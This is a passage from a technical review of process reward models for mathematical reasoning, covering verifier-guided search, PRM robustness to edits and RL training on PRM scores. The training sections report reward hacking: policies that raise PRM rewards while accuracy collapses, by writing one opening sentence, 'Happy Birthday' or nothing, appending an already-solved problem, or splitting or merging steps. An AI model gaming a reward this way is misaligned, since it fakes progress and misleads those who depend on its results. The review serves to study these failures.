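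$$\frac{p(1-\beta)}{p(1-\beta)+(1-p)\alpha}.$$

With a false-negative rate β of 0.5, the verifier accepts only 15 of the 30 right solutions but still accepts 14 wrong ones, so the ceiling on accuracy falls from 68% to 52%. False negatives lower the ceiling whenever the false-positive rate α is above zero, as it is for any real PRM. With eight samples, best-of-N is already close to the ceiling, at 67.5% accuracy without false negatives and 49.7% with them.

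For a given problem, the ceiling depends on the ratio (1 − β)/α. A stricter threshold that halves both α and the share of correct solutions accepted leaves the ceiling unchanged. The ratio matters for PRISM, the training method that Agrawal and colleagues propose, because PRISM reduces false positives but increases false negatives.

The ceiling is lowest on hard problems. With p = 0.01, α = 0.2 and no false negatives, it is about 5%, even though coverage approaches 100% as N grows. But the ceiling applies only when the program returns a single accepted solution. If 68% of the accepted solutions are right, a majority vote among them will almost always be right once there are enough of them. Agrawal and colleagues use weighted voting in their search and best-of-N experiments, so their theorem doesn't describe those results.

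### From a ceiling to a decline

A yes-or-no verifier that accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones can't push accuracy below p. A graded score can, if wrong solutions are overrepresented among the very highest scores. Suppose 30% of solutions are right and a PRM gives these (invented) scores:

| Score | Share of right solutions | Share of wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 78% |
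| High | 79% | 20% |
| Very high | 1% | 2% |

Best-of-N accuracy rises from 30% at N = 1 to 56% at N = 8, then falls to 33% at N = 64 and 18% at N = 256. With eight samples, the best score is usually "high", and 63% of solutions with that score are right. But with hundreds of samples, at least one usually scores "very high", and only 18% of solutions with that score are right. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates a similar rise and fall exactly for a case with five possible outputs. Stronger selection on a flawed score first raises the true reward from 0.31 to about 0.68, then lowers it towards 0.10 as selection concentrates on one output.

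In real best-of-N results, accuracy seems to level off rather than collapse as N grows. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) used several verifiers to choose among Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's solutions to MATH-500 problems. As N rose from 8 to 128, coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution among the N, grew from 73.8% to 90.2%. Accuracy rose only from 54.2% to 54.6% when a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data chose the solution, and fell from 51.6% to 49.2% when an ORM did.

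### Losing every valid path

The clearest evidence of harm from step-level search comes from *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025). The team ran beam search with two 7B policy models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, guided by either a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data or a value model trained on final answers. Each search kept b partial solutions, sampled eight continuations of each and ended with b finished solutions. The team compared these with b independent attempts. The table gives the difference in coverage on MATH-500 for DeepSeekMath, in percentage points.

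| Guide | Finished solutions | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value model | 1 | +11.6 | +23.0 | +21.3 | +17.7 | +7.0 |
| Value model | 32 | −3.1 | −6.0 | −15.6 | −19.3 | −23.9 |
| PRM | 1 | +8.5 | +18.9 | +12.1 | +13.5 | +2.5 |
| PRM | 32 | −11.6 | −24.4 | −42.5 | −43.8 | −37.8 |

Search did better at every level of difficulty with one finished solution but worse at every level with 32, and the losses were largest on the harder problems. When the team left the Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's loss on them grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

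To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined failed searches that kept 8 of 64 candidates at each step. They called a candidate valid if its hard Monte Carlo label was 1, meaning that at least one completion reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, valid candidates were available at some step, but the verifier ranked them all too low to be kept. In the rest, the policy model had written no valid candidate at some step.

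These percentages are only for searches guided by the value model. The team expected PRM-guided search to behave similarly but didn't measure it. As with any hard Monte Carlo label, a beginning that is unlikely to lead to a correct answer can also count as valid, so some of these failures may have done little harm.

Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution, tends to understate the benefit of search, which is meant to give up some variety to raise the share of correct solutions. Thirty-two independent attempts have 32 different openings, while the 32 solutions from a beam search may all come from a few. Suppose search finds only correct solutions on 60% of problems and none on the rest, while independent sampling finds one correct solution among 32 on 80% of problems. Despite its lower coverage, search will usually return more correct answers unless the verifier that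 picks the final answer is very good. Coverage is the appropriate measure when a program can reliably check every solution, as in formal theorem proving.

Counting finished solutions also leaves out most of the search's compute. A search that finishes one solution generates eight candidates at every step, so beating a single attempt doesn't show that it is more efficient. With 32 finished solutions, the search generates 256 candidates per step and still has lower coverage than 32 independent attempts, so matching the compute would widen the gap.

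The quality of the PRM is another limitation. Yu and colleagues describe the Math-Shepherd labels as noisy and sometimes missing, and suspect that this is why their PRM did worse than the value model. They did not test larger verifiers or more training data.

### How many candidates are too many?

A theory of when wider search should stop helping comes from Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*. They assume that each selection has one sound candidate and n − 1 faulty ones, that the sound one's true quality is higher by Δ, and that every score has the same bell-shaped noise with standard deviation σ. The highest faulty score then exceeds the faulty candidates' true quality by about

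$$\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(n-1)}.$$

Setting this equal to Δ gives the largest pool that they expect to be useful:

$$\hat n = 1+\exp\!\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right).$$

The limit grows quickly as the verifier improves, from about 8 candidates when Δ is twice σ to about 91 when Δ is three times σ. In practice, it therefore makes sense to improve the verifier before widening the search.

Selection can still help when the pool exceeds the formula's limit. In the opening example, Δ is twice σ, so the limit is 8 candidates. With 16, the sound continuation is still selected 59% of the time, compared with 6% for a random pick. Its chances fall as the pool grows because the model includes only one sound candidate. If a fixed share of candidates were sound, this kind of noise would make larger pools more reliable, because sound candidates would make up a growing share of the highest scorers. Larger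 pools would then be less reliable only if the errors favoured faulty candidates, as in the example with "very high" scores.

Dalal and colleagues tested two kinds of score on the MR-Ben questions. One came from a PRM trained on Math-Shepherd data, and the other was perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text higher probability. Each policy model computed the perplexity of its own reasoning, and the search favored candidates with lower perplexity. A search of width k generated k² candidates at each step and kept k, so a width of 1 involved no selection.

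| Policy model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.3% | 71.4% | 71.7% | **75.1%** |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.7% | 54.3% | 59.2% | **65.4%** |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.4% | 38.5% | 42.3% | **51.2%** |

Only perplexity made wider search harmful, and only for two of the three models. PRM guidance gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points, with no sign of a lasting decline up to width 4, or 16 candidates per step. The team stopped there because one run on one subject took about a week on one GPU. The results show that a poor score can make search harmful, but not whether, or at what width, PRM guidance starts to do worse. The team also compared search with a single attempt, not with a majority vote that uses the same compute.

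One suggested warning sign is a small gap between the two best scores. When perplexity guided the search on biology questions, the gap was below 0.1 in 44% of selections. In one case, a path to the wrong answer beat a path to the right one by 0.009. A small gap can also mean the two continuations are equally good, so testing a wider search on a few problems with known answers is more useful.

### Accuracy instead of coverage

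Later studies measured the accuracy of the search's final answer, and most found that it plateaued. Zhang, Shan and colleagues increased the number of candidates per step from 4 to 100, using verifiers trained on Math-Shepherd data. With a 7B PRM guiding Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy on MATH-500 was 52.1% with 4 candidates, 59.9% with 20 and 60.1% with 100. With Llama-3.1-8B as both the policy model and the PRM's base, accuracy rose only from 37.9% to 40.1% and then fell to 39.5%. These figures are slightly inflated because the team reports the best of three beam widths for each number of candidates.

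These PRMs were trained on the same dataset as the PRM that lost 37.8 points of coverage on Level 5 problems, yet accuracy didn't collapse. The policy models differ, so the studies aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the earlier loss was a loss of variety.

Gan and colleagues found a similar plateau in September 2026 with a better PRM. They used Qwen3-1.7B as the policy model. Their search kept four partial solutions and generated 4, 8 or 12 continuations of each, for a total of 16 to 48 candidates per step.

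| Guide | MATH-500, 4 continuations | 8 | 12 | Gaokao, 4 continuations | 8 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B PRM, human step labels only | 62.3% | 59.8% | 61.4% | 52.6% | 53.3% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 74.8% | 74.0% | 75.8% | 58.5% | 55.6% | 59.3% |
| The team's 4B model | **76.0%** | **78.6%** | **79.8%** | **63.5%** | **65.8%** | **67.9%** |

Tripling the number of continuations made little difference for the two PRMs, but the team's own model, which combines step labels with outcome labels and allows for repaired errors, gained about four points on each test set. The limit therefore depends on the verifier, although 48 candidates is a moderate number and performance could still decline with more.

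The same study suggests that guiding a search is harder for a PRM than choosing among finished solutions. On MATH-500 solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, best-of-N with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B averaged 79.9% accuracy for N from 8 to 128, about four points above its best beam search result. The PRM trained only on human step labels averaged 76.0% in best-of-N, but when it guided the search, accuracy fell below the 65.8% that the policy model achieved in a single attempt. Differences in sampling settings could explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it.

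*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search* compared best-of-N with a wider range of search methods. None did better than best-of-N, though they used more compute. Beam search and Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly returns to promising branches, came closest. The searches that relied on the PRM's scores at every point did significantly worse.

Results outside mathematics are mixed. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) tested beam search on open-ended tasks, with a language model scoring partial answers from 0 to 100. Increasing the number of candidates per step from 4 to 20 improved results in every setting, but with Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, search did worse than generating a single answer, especially with fewer candidates.

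### Pruning less

An obvious remedy is to keep a larger share of the candidates. The detailed results of Zhang, Shan and colleagues allow a fairly direct test because they include searches that drop no candidates. If the program writes 20 candidates and keeps all 20, each gets one continuation, and the search amounts to best-of-20. The table gives MATH-500 accuracy with Qwen2.5-3B as the policy model and 7B verifiers.

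| Verifier | Keep 20 of 20 | Keep 10 | Keep 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPRM, step scores derived from outcome training | **54.2%** | 52.7% | 49.5% |
| Ordinary PRM | 56.7% | **59.9%** | 57.1% |
| CRM, the team's own method | 57.8% | 61.4% | **62.9%** |

The best amount of pruning seems to depend on the verifier. With the weakest verifier, any pruning reduced accuracy. The ordinary PRM did best when the search kept half the candidates, and the strongest verifier did best when the search kept a quarter. CRM estimates the chance that each step is the first to go wrong and scores a partial solution by the probability that no step has gone wrong so far.

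Yu and colleagues also tested wider beams by having verifiers choose among 256 first steps. Keeping more steps made it more likely that at least one of them was valid, but the verifiers still fell far short of perfect selection even when they kept 16.

### Relying less on the verifier

Another remedy is to draw candidates at random, favoring those with higher scores. Yu and colleagues tested one version in which the probability of choosing a candidate with score v is proportional to e^{v/τ}. With τ = 0.1, a candidate scoring 1 is about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen as one scoring 0. With τ = 10, it is only 1.1 times as likely, so the scores barely affect the choice.

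Selecting beginnings almost at random kept at least one valid beginning more often than taking the eight the value model scored highest. The improvement was 1.6 points on GSM8K, 6.1 on MATH and 11.2 on Level 5 problems when those problems were left out of the training data. This result counts against the value model, but the measure again favours varied selections. A search could keep one valid beginning at every step and still return the wrong answer, and the team doesn't report how random selection affected final answers.

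They also tried completing each partial solution once and replacing its score with the value model's score for the completed solution. This helped less, gaining 1.7 points on MATH, and it requires writing a full solution for every candidate.

Particle filtering searches by random selection. It keeps a group of partial solutions and repeatedly samples from it, so high-scoring ones tend to be copied and low-scoring ones tend to disappear. An overconfident PRM can still fill the group with copies of one partial solution that scored well early. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) proposes a variant that resists this. The variant consistently beat standard particle filtering on AIME 2024 with a weak PRM, a 1.5B policy model and groups of 2 to 32 partial solutions. AIME 2024 has few problems, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

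Joo and Klabjan keep the search deterministic but look for choices that hold up under plausible errors in the scores. Their method needs no extra training. It improved on ordinary PRM-guided search by 17–35% on average and beat the other methods in 14 of 16 settings.

A program can also search without a verifier. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) includes a version of beam search that returns the solution with the highest estimated probability under the policy model. Its guarantee doesn't depend on the accuracy of any reward model, but the most probable solution can still be wrong. The perplexity results of Dalal and colleagues suggest that a model's confidence can be a poor guide to correct reasoning.

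### Going back after a mistake

All these searches only add steps to the partial solutions they keep. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) study a search that can also erase its latest step. They aim to sample from the right distribution of solutions rather than find the highest-scoring one.

They first show how small errors build up. Suppose a model writes strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c* with equal probability, and a string is valid if it contains no *c*. The verifier overrates every string ending in *a* by 10%. A program that weights each possible next letter by the verifier's score never writes *c*, but it writes *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. Over 400 letters, it writes about 210 *a*'s instead of 200, a shift of one standard deviation. Over 10,000 letters, the shift is almost five standard deviations, so the program hardly ever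 produces a typical valid string. Every string is still valid, so in this example the errors distort the distribution without producing wrong answers.

Their algorithm, VGB, moves at random through the tree of partial solutions. The weight for going back is the verifier's score for the current beginning. The weight for each continuation is its score times its probability under the policy model. If the scores are consistent, the continuation weights add up to the current score, and VGB is equally likely to go back or forward. If a faulty step has a score of 0.8 but its continuations average only 0.2, VGB goes back with probability 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2), or 80%. Low scores on later steps can thus correct an earlier overestimate. (At each turn, VGB also stays where it is half the time, which the proof requires.)

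Rohatgi and colleagues prove that this prevents errors from building up with length if every score is within a constant factor of the true value and the program can check finished solutions exactly. The number of moves in one run then grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, and the program may need several runs because a run can end on an unfinished solution. The bound on the number of moves also grows with the fourth power of the error factor, which is at least ten if the PRM gives a score of 0.2 to a beginning whose true value is 0.02. For a program that can't check finished solutions exactly, they prove a weaker guarantee under a condition on the average error, with a much larger bound on the number of moves.

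In experiments with trained verifiers, VGB balanced accuracy and variety better than two standard methods when completing strings of nested brackets. When Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote test cases for Python functions, VGB matched the correct distribution of lengths more closely than forward-only sampling, with an error of 69.8 against 92.2. These improvements mostly required more computation. The experiments did not cover mathematical reasoning, where a final check is often unavailable and PRM scores can be wrong by large factors on hard problems.

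## Do process reward models reward correct steps or plausible ones?

Some PRMs respond to more than surface plausibility, since their scores drop sharply when a solution no longer fits the numbers in the problem. But PRMs also score many wrong steps as correct, and a policy model trained to raise PRM scores often learns to do so without solving more problems.

The strongest form of the hypothesis that PRMs reward plausibility is that a step's score depends only on how much the step reads like good mathematics. Editing a solution can test this. If an edit breaks the logic but keeps the wording, a PRM that judges only the surface should give the same score, while one that judges correctness should give a lower one. If an edit changes the wording but keeps the logic, a PRM that judges correctness should give the same score. Missed errors alone can't establish the hypothesis, since a PRM might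 assess the logic but do it badly.

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) add the requirement that when a PRM is used in training, a policy model that earns higher scores should also get more answers right.

### Right and wrong steps on PRMBench

Agrawal and colleagues report how often verifiers accept the correct steps in PRMBench and reject the incorrect ones, most of which GPT-4o inserted into correct solutions. The fourth column is the share of correct steps accepted minus the share of incorrect steps accepted. A verifier that ignored the text would score zero.

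| Verifier | Right steps accepted | Wrong steps rejected | Difference in acceptance | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 30.7% | 26 points | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 21.2% | 17 points | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 50.9% | 34 points | 64.3 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 73.9% | 26 points | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o | 82.9% | 58.2% | 41 points | 66.8 |

Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps. GenPRM-7B rejects almost three-quarters of them, but it also rejects nearly half of the right ones. By this measure, the two models distinguish right steps from wrong ones equally well and differ mainly in strictness. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B gets a much higher PRMScore because it is more lenient and about 84% of the steps in the benchmark are right.

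Agrawal and colleagues conclude that both classifiers and generative PRMs give too much credit to plausible but wrong steps. GenPRM-7B is a clear exception, since its main fault is rejecting correct steps.

The scores by category also complicate the conclusion. Apart from the category that contains no errors, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B scores highest on false statements made with great confidence (78.5). This should be one of its worst categories if confident wording easily led it to accept false steps. It scores lowest on redundant steps (49.1) and circular reasoning (55.0), not far above the score of about 46 for a verifier that accepts everything, but such steps can be true.

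### Do unbalanced labels cause the leniency?

Agrawal and colleagues trace the leniency to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct, because even a wrong solution usually contains several correct steps before its first error. Ordinary training on this data therefore biases a PRM toward predicting that a step is correct.

Bayes' rule shows how this works. For a PRM that has learned its training data perfectly,

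$$\frac{\Pr(\text{right}\mid\text{text})}{\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid\text{text})}=\frac{0.731}{0.269}\times\frac{\Pr(\text{text}\mid\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{text}\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

The first fraction on the right is 2.7. A step whose text is equally typical of right and wrong steps therefore scores 0.73 and passes a threshold of 0.5. The PRM rejects a step only if its text is more than 2.7 times as typical of wrong steps as of right ones. This is sensible where about 73% of steps are right. A higher threshold would make the PRM stricter without retraining.

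The explanation is plausible for PRMs trained on PRM800K, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on different solutions. Its training data may be just as unbalanced, but we can't tell that from the PRM800K figures.

Their own method, PRISM, starts from the Qwen PRM and trains it on pairs of steps. Both steps in a pair follow the same beginning, and one is right (s⁺) and the other wrong (s⁻). The training objective is to minimise

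$$-\log\sigma\big(r(s^+)-r(s^-)\big)$$

which depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the right step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, ordinary training treats the 0.80 as a large error. PRISM needs only to widen the gap.

The first pairs come from human labels in PRM800K. The team makes more by using a later step from the same solution as a wrong next step. In a solution to a quadratic equation, for example, stating the roots before simplifying the equation counts as wrong, even if the roots are correct. Training begins with pairs that the PRM already separates well and moves on to harder ones. The table gives the results on PRMBench.

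| Training | Wrong steps accepted | Right steps rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen PRM | 69.3% | 4.3% |
| Ordinary objective, 132,000 pairs | 67.0% | 6.0% |
| Pair objective, 12,000 pairs | 61.1% | 7.1% |
| PRISM | **47.1%** | 12.7% |

PRISM widens the difference in acceptance between right and wrong steps from 26 to 40 points, so it does more than make the PRM stricter. It may have benefited from training on the original PRM800K solutions behind PRMBench, but that alone doesn't explain the gain, since the ordinary objective achieved little with the same kind of data.

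The category scores suggest that PRISM mostly learned to reject steps that are out of place. By the last training stage, the score for circular reasoning had risen from 55.0 to 66.0 and the score for missing premises from 57.7 to 62.4. The average for the four categories about false or inconsistent statements was 71.0 before and after. Using later steps as wrong examples would likely have this effect, because many of those steps are true but come too early.

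The benefit disappears on the natural errors in ProcessBench. PRISM's average F1 is 72.3 after the third training stage, compared with 73.0 for the original PRM. On OlympiadBench, PRISM finds the error in 58.5% of faulty solutions, up from 54.6% for the original PRM, but accepts only 72.6% of correct solutions, down from 85.5%.

Agrawal and colleagues nevertheless report improvements of up to 33% in choosing answers and up to 22% in guided search. They used only 100 problems from MATH-500. They also used weighted voting, in which a stricter PRM can help simply because bad solutions add less to their answers' totals.

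### Changing the words or the logic

PRMBench changes only the logic, so it can't separate the effects of wording and logic. Tiwari and colleagues changed each in turn. They had GPT-4o edit ProcessBench solutions or their problems in eight ways and measured the change in score,

$$\Delta R = R(\text{edited})-R(\text{original}).$$

The solution score R is the lowest step score for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and the last step score for Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B. The table gives the average changes.

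| Edit | Qwen PRM | Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrase the steps | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Add words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Remove words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| Reorder the text within a step | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Change the numbers in the problem | **−0.85** | **−0.45** |
| Insert an unfounded assumption | **−0.78** | −0.15 |
| Swap in a different problem | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Remove the problem | −0.07 | −0.20 |

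Changing the numbers in a problem lowers PRM scores a great deal, especially the Qwen PRM's, while rewording hardly affects them on average. In one example, Jeff works 3 miles from home and walks there and back five times a week. In the edited problem, he works 8 miles away and makes the trip seven times a week, but the solution still uses the old numbers. The solution is as fluent as before, so a PRM that judged only fluency should not lower the score.

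The small effect of inserted assumptions on the Skywork PRM's score is harder to interpret. One inserted sentence assumes that a and b are both greater than 20. If no later step uses this assumption, the final answer stays right. Tiwari and colleagues treat the Skywork score as an estimate of the chance of success, so there is little reason to expect an unused assumption to lower it. The small effect is a weakness only if the score is supposed to measure whether every step is justified.

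The paper's text and summary table conflict on the swapped-problem results. According to the text, the Skywork PRM reliably penalises the mismatch, with score changes peaking at −0.8, while the Qwen PRM mostly misses it. In the table, however, the Qwen PRM's scores fall more on average. The table also lists an average change of −0.20 for the Skywork PRM, with a standard deviation of 0.25. At most 15% of its changes can then be −0.8 or lower, so the text and table can't both be right. The swapped-problem test is therefore poor evidence about either PRM until someone repeats it.

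If the table is right, the Qwen PRM penalises a few changed numbers more than a completely different problem. This may be because "3 miles" contradicts "8 miles", whereas nothing in a problem about a rope contradicts a calculation about Jeff's walk.

### Repetition, order and length

A second study suggests that some surface changes do matter. In *EST-PRM*, Shihab, Afrin and colleagues (2026) tested five PRMs on 4,687 solutions, after planting an error in about half of the solutions they generated. They inserted steps that restate earlier ones, reordered steps that don't depend on each other, or added phrases such as "clearly" and "by definition". The table gives the original correlation between the PRMs' scores and whether the answer was right, and how far it fell after each change.

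| Verifier | Original correlation | Restated steps | Reordered steps | Confident phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 0.381 | 0.128 | **0.152** | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 0.434 | **0.089** | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| Skywork-o1-Open-PRM | 0.412 | 0.048 | **0.115** | 0.020 |
| DeepSeek-Math-PRM | 0.395 | **0.093** | 0.049 | 0.010 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-8B | 0.100 | −0.059 | −0.014 | 0.002 |
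| Llama-3-8B critic | 0.340 | 0.010 | 0.014 | 0.006 |

Confident phrases had little effect on any of the PRMs, which fits the PRMBench result for confident falsehoods. Restated and reordered steps had much larger effects, and the PRMs differed in which of the two affected them more. The RLHFlow PRM looks robust mainly because its scores barely tracked the answers to begin with.

Restated steps raised the score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions for the Qwen PRM. Much of this may come from the aggregation rule. The paper's analysis assumes that a solution's score is the average of its step scores. If m new steps with average score r̄_new join k steps with average score r̄, the solution's score changes by

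$$\frac{m}{k+m}\,(\bar r_{\text{new}}-\bar r).$$

Suppose a solution has the (invented) step scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9. Adding four restatements that score 0.95 each raises the average from 0.73 to 0.84, while the minimum stays at 0.2. The PRM may be right to give each restatement a high score, since a true statement remains true when repeated, but averaging the scores lets the repetition hide the error.

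Reordering is better evidence that PRMs react to something other than logic. However, experts found that the edit had invalidated 11.3% of the reordered solutions they checked. They checked only 500 edited solutions in total, so some invalid ones probably remain, and a PRM should give those lower scores.

Step length is another surface feature that may affect PRM scores. *CoLD* (2025) treats it as a bias and trains a separate estimator to subtract the part of the score that comes from length alone. The tiny effect of added words in *Reward Under Attack* doesn't necessarily contradict this, since naturally long steps may differ from short ones in ways that padding doesn't reproduce.

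### Does the PRM need the problem?

The changed-number test shows that a PRM can detect a conflict between a solution and its problem. In *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested how much a PRM relies on the problem when there is no conflict. They had verifiers choose among solutions to a problem when the problem was included, removed or replaced with another. The table gives accuracy averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and Minerva Math.

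| Verifier and solutions | One attempt | Problem present | Removed | Replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork PRM 7B, 16 from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 64.4% | 67.4% | 67.2% | 64.7% |
| RLHFlow PRM 8B, 8 from Llama-3.2 1B | 24.8% | 33.0% | 31.1% | 23.2% |
| RLHFlow ORM 8B, 8 from Llama-3.2 1B | 24.8% | 35.2% | 32.2% | 24.0% |

The verifiers kept most of their advantage over a single attempt when they were not shown the problem, but lost nearly all of it when they were shown the wrong problem. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models check whether a solution is consistent, but do not really assess how it follows from the problem.

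This result is less alarming than it may sound, because a solution usually repeats the numbers it uses, so a verifier can often find an arithmetic mistake without seeing the problem. In the class-average solution, the faulty seventh step contradicts the correct total written just before it. Catching such a contradiction means checking consistency, which is a large part of checking mathematics and quite different from judging fluency.

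A consistency check can't catch a solution that misreads the problem and then solves the wrong version correctly. If the solution to the class-average problem had started with 22 students scoring 80 instead of 20, a verifier could find the mistake only by reading the problem statement. Removing the problem should therefore hurt performance more on tests where such misreadings are common.

The ORM behaves much like the PRM trained on related data, so the weakness isn't specific to step-level scoring. The scores also don't seem to depend only on the answer. In a separate measurement with a smaller Skywork PRM, scores changed most when Xu and colleagues removed all the working and left only the final answer.

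### Training a policy on the scores

A policy model under training can find weaknesses that a fixed list of edits misses. Reward hacking happens when the policy raises its reward without getting better at the task.

Tiwari and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2024 problems with a PRM's score as the only reward. With the Skywork 1.5B PRM, the average reward climbed from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen 7B PRM, the reward reached 1.0 within the first 100 training steps and accuracy fell to zero. The model trained with the Qwen PRM answered every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

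To see where the first policy's higher scores came from, the team reworded its solutions to AIME 2025 problems. Solutions averaged 0.246 before training, 0.641 after training and 0.472 when the trained policy's solutions were reworded, so rewording removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%. Rewording ordinary solutions had lowered scores by only 0.02 on average, though that test used a larger Skywork PRM. Evidently, even if rewording ordinary solutions barely changes a PRM's scores, a policy can still learn particular wording that raises them.

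The other 57% doesn't necessarily come from better reasoning, because rewording keeps a solution's structure, including how elaborate it is, and the policy may have learned to exploit that too. Accuracy was near zero, so there is no evidence that the mathematics improved.

The team also searched directly for text that raises the scores of flawed solutions. This search worked very well against the small Skywork PRM but hardly at all against the two 7B PRMs.

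AIME is very hard for a 1.5B policy, which initially solves hardly any of the problems. If it solves a problem 1% of the time, 16 attempts include a right answer only 15% of the time, so even a perfect answer checker would give the policy little to learn from. So the low final accuracy is partly due to the choice of problems.

A PRM that looks for errors is right to accept the single empty sentence, because the sentence contains none. So this also isn't a clear case of a PRM mistaking plausibility for correctness. The mistake is to use the PRM's score as the whole reward, because then nothing requires the policy to finish the problem.

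### When PRM training works

With stronger policies and more suitable problems, PRM scores can improve accuracy. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 8,000 MATH problems, with rewards from a PRM trained on PRM800K. Average accuracy on five test sets rose from 39.5% to 49.3%, compared with 48.3% when the reward came from checking final answers. Such a gain would be unlikely if the PRM's scores measured only style.

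How the scores were used in training mattered a great deal. The usual method credits each step with its own score plus the discounted scores of later steps. In one nine-step response, this made the three opening steps, which only planned the solution, more likely and the flawed working after them less likely. The policy learned to plan without solving, and it collapsed after 25 training steps. Cheng and colleagues instead credited every step up to and including the lowest-scoring one with that lowest score, and gave later steps no credit.

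This kept training stable for longer, but reward hacking still set in at step 270. The policy began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. A classifier PRM scores a harmless opening before it can detect that nothing follows. The published accuracies come from the best saved version of each policy, not from the end of training.

Adding answer checks for a tenth of the problems prevented the hacking and raised the average to 53.3%. Most of this gain comes from one small test, the 2023 AMC, where the percentages correspond to 33 right answers out of 40 instead of 24. On the other four tests, training with PRM scores, answer checks or the mixture gives averages between 45.3% and 46.0%, so the mixture's clearest benefit is stability.

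A generative PRM can avoid the problem of empty responses because it can read the whole solution before giving a verdict. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) rewarded Qwen2.5-Math-7B with the final yes-or-no verdict of a PRM that wrote out a check of every step. The resulting policy averaged 47.4% accuracy across six test sets, compared with 43.9% for a policy rewarded by checking its answers, and did better on all six. Random rewards did not improve accuracy on the three sets where the team tried them.

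This reward also needed safeguards. Without a rule allowing only one answer per response, the policy appended a different problem that it had already solved. The PRM scored the appended problem and gave full marks, while accuracy fell almost to zero. When the reward included the share of correct steps, the policy split simple operations into many small steps. When another formula divided the step rewards by the number of steps, the policy put its entire solution into one step. In each case, the policy exploited the reward's format or arithmetic more than mathematical style.

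Outside mathematics, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes similar reward hacking in agents that take many actions to complete a task. With a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, the process reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. Training several PRMs on different parts of the data didn't help, because all their scores rose together.

If false positives cause much of the reward hacking, a stricter PRM should work better as a reward. Agrawal and colleagues trained a Qwen2.5-1.5B policy using either the original Qwen PRM or PRISM as the reward. PRISM led to higher accuracy on GSM8K (42.5% against 31.2%) and slightly higher on MATH-500 (15.8% against 14.2%), but lower accuracy on Minerva Math and OlympiadBench. The comparison leaves out the untrained policy, so it doesn't show whether training with either PRM improved accuracy.

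### Exact step rewards have side effects too

A policy can also satisfy step-level rewards in unwanted ways when they don't come from a learned PRM. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (July 2026) trained the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K with rewards that a program could calculate exactly. The process reward was the share of steps that matched the reference solution, with a penalty for much longer solutions. The outcome reward depended only on the final answer.

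| Reward | Accuracy, 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Process only | **63.7%** | 22% |
| 90% process, 10% outcome | 61.1% | **60%** |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% |

The process reward gave the highest accuracy, but its solutions were the least often valid as a whole. They were also much longer than the reference solutions, and sometimes repeated steps or contradicted themselves. This conflicts with the claim in the paper's abstract that process-only training produces more valid steps.

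These results come from single training runs, and the validity figures from only 45 problems. The process reward also used worked solutions, which a PRM doesn't have, so the ten-point lead in accuracy is weak evidence about PRMs. The validity figures are more relevant, and suggest that rewarding individual steps can make the whole solution worse even when fluent text can't pass for a correct calculation.

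### Are PRMs "fluency detectors"?

In *Reward Under Attack*, changed numbers and unfounded assumptions lower Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B's scores by about 0.8, even though most or all of the solution's wording stays the same. For this model, that result counts against the paper's plain-language summary, which describes current PRMs as more like "fluency detectors" than checkers of reasoning.

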